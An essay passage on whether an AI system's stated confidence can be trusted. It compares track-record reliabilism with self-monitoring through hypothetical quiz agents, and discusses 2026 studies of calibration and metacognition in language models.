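Reliabilism, a view in the theory of knowledge, gives this attitude a philosophical basis. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Similarly, we trust a thermometer because someone has checked it against known temperatures, whether it contains alcohol or an electronic sensor. By the same reasoning, if an agent has been right 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, we can rely on its next report of 90% without asking whether it monitors itself.

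Suppose a user gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 4 for accepting a wrong one, and scores 0 for rejecting an answer. She breaks even when an answer has an 80% chance of being right, so she should accept only answers above that level. With either A or B, she accepts the 500 familiar answers, of which 450 are right, and scores 450 − 200 = 250, so the difference in process doesn't matter to her. Agent D is equally well calibrated, but it reports 75% confidence for every answer, so she accepts none and scores 0.

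The information a confidence report must provide depends on the decision it will be used for. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* points out that several practical methods assume that a model's confidence reflects its own ability. These include selective abstention, in which a model declines some questions, and routing, in which the most confident of several models gets the question. But abstention could work with only an estimate of what is hard for language models in general, because those questions tend to be hard for this model too. That estimate would not be enough for routing, because an estimate that all the models share gives no reason to prefer one of them.

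A calibration curve describes only the questions used to produce it and may not hold for others, just as a thermometer checked only between 0 and 40 °C may be useless in an oven. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' confidence rose with their accuracy overall, but how overconfident they were varied from one set of questions to another. In one set, the researchers could make the task harder by allowing a smaller margin of error, and the models became more overconfident as the margin shrank. A developer's claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore of little use unless it specifies which questions were tested.

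### When conditions change

The process matters once conditions change, because it determines which changes do harm. The table shows what happens to A and B after four changes to the original quiz, if the user still accepts only answers with more than 80% confidence.

| Change | A's ECE | B's ECE | User's score with A | User's score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 800 of the 1,000 questions are obscure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
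| Both learn 100 obscure answers | 0 | 0.03 | 300 | 250 |
| Both forget 250 familiar answers | 0 | 0.075 | 125 | −125 |
| Both learn 100 wrong answers to obscure questions | 0.09 | 0.06 | −150 | 250 |

The agents' accuracy falls to 60% on the questions they have forgotten. A lowers its confidence to match, but B still reports 90% confidence on every familiar question. B now gets only 75% of the familiar questions right, so the user loses points by trusting it.

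In the last row, A has learned wrong answers and retrieves them as strongly as right ones, so it reports 90% confidence and gets none of them right. B misleads the user less here because it can't detect how strong its own memories are and never reports more than 60% on an obscure question. Self-monitoring helps only when the monitored signal is a good guide to the truth.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compared models that researchers had weakened in different ways, for example by degrading part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short or storing its numbers less precisely. Models with comparable accuracy often differed dramatically in how overconfident they were. Partial or outdated memories caused much stronger overconfidence than complete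 ignorance or reasoning from evidence given to the model. So checking that a model is as accurate as the one it replaces isn't enough to establish that its confidence is still right.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested more directly what carries over to new questions. They trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering each multiple-choice question, how likely they were to pick the right option. On test questions from categories left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the percentages the untrained models stated.

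The researchers then asked whether this confidence followed a model's accuracy or its consistency, meaning how far it concentrates its probability on one option. If there are $K$ options and the probabilities have entropy $H$, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

A model that assigns a probability of 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. Its chance of answering correctly is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

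When models were trained and tested on arithmetic, their confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.23. On questions about medicine and other sciences, the same models' confidence correlated more strongly with consistency, by 0.14. The further a question was from the training questions, the more confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. In an example with medical questions, a model was far too confident on many questions for which it reliably chose the same wrong option.

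Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency first-person metacognition, because a model reads a property of its own state. They call the use of learned accuracy third-person, because an observer could learn it from the same examples. These roughly correspond to A's method and B's. The B-like signal worked better on questions similar to the training examples. The A-like signal generalised better to other questions, but it could not expose errors that the model made consistently. However, training left the networks unable to answer questions, so each was predicting the accuracy of the model it had been before training. "First-person" may therefore be a slight overstatement.

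Corrections can become inaccurate even within one task. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026), models stated their confidence, retrieved more evidence and stated it again. The researchers fitted a correction to the confidence stated before retrieval, much as the outsider did for agent C. After retrieval, one model, Mistral, gave nearly all its confidence reports in the top tenth of the scale. Those reports averaged 93%, but the model was right 79% of the time. The correction lowered its confidence to 56%, turning 14 points of overconfidence into 23 points of underconfidence, because it didn't account for the model becoming more accurate with the new evidence.

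Reported confidence that barely changes when the evidence changes is also a warning sign. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model's confidence changed by less than 6% when it answered the same questions about videos after seeing 6 frames instead of 18. The researchers conclude that its confidence does not track the quality of the evidence. They may be right, but six frames could be enough for many questions, and confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does.

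### The case for more than a track record

One response to changing conditions is to keep the record up to date. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates a model's confidence partly by counting its past results. The researchers tested the method on versions of Qwen3.5 with between 397 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with a record of its own results. Task accuracy fell sharply as the models got smaller, but the method's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones barely changed. According to the paper, counting a track record needs no capability. The method beat the models' stated confidence in all 24 comparisons on reasoning tasks, though its lead shrank from 0.070 to 0.047.

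This favours reliabilists, since a system can keep its confidence useful without special insight into itself. But someone has to notice that conditions have changed and collect new results, and the user may rely on the old record in the meantime. An updated record can also be too coarse, like B's corrected 66% on obscure questions.

Knowing the process helps most before new results are available. If we know that B reads topic labels, we can predict that it will cope with a harder mix of topics but not with forgetting. If we know that A relies on retrieval, we have reason to worry about false information in what it learns. A track record from the original quiz doesn't support any of these predictions. This is a reason to find out what a confidence report depends on, but not to insist on self-monitoring, which was the more dangerous process when the agents had learned wrong answers.

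The argument is strongest where mistakes are rare and serious. To be 95% sure that answers given with near certainty are wrong less than once in 1,000, an examiner needs about 3,000 such answers without an error. The answers also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. If the system changes, she has to start again or find some other reason to think the change did not affect its confidence.
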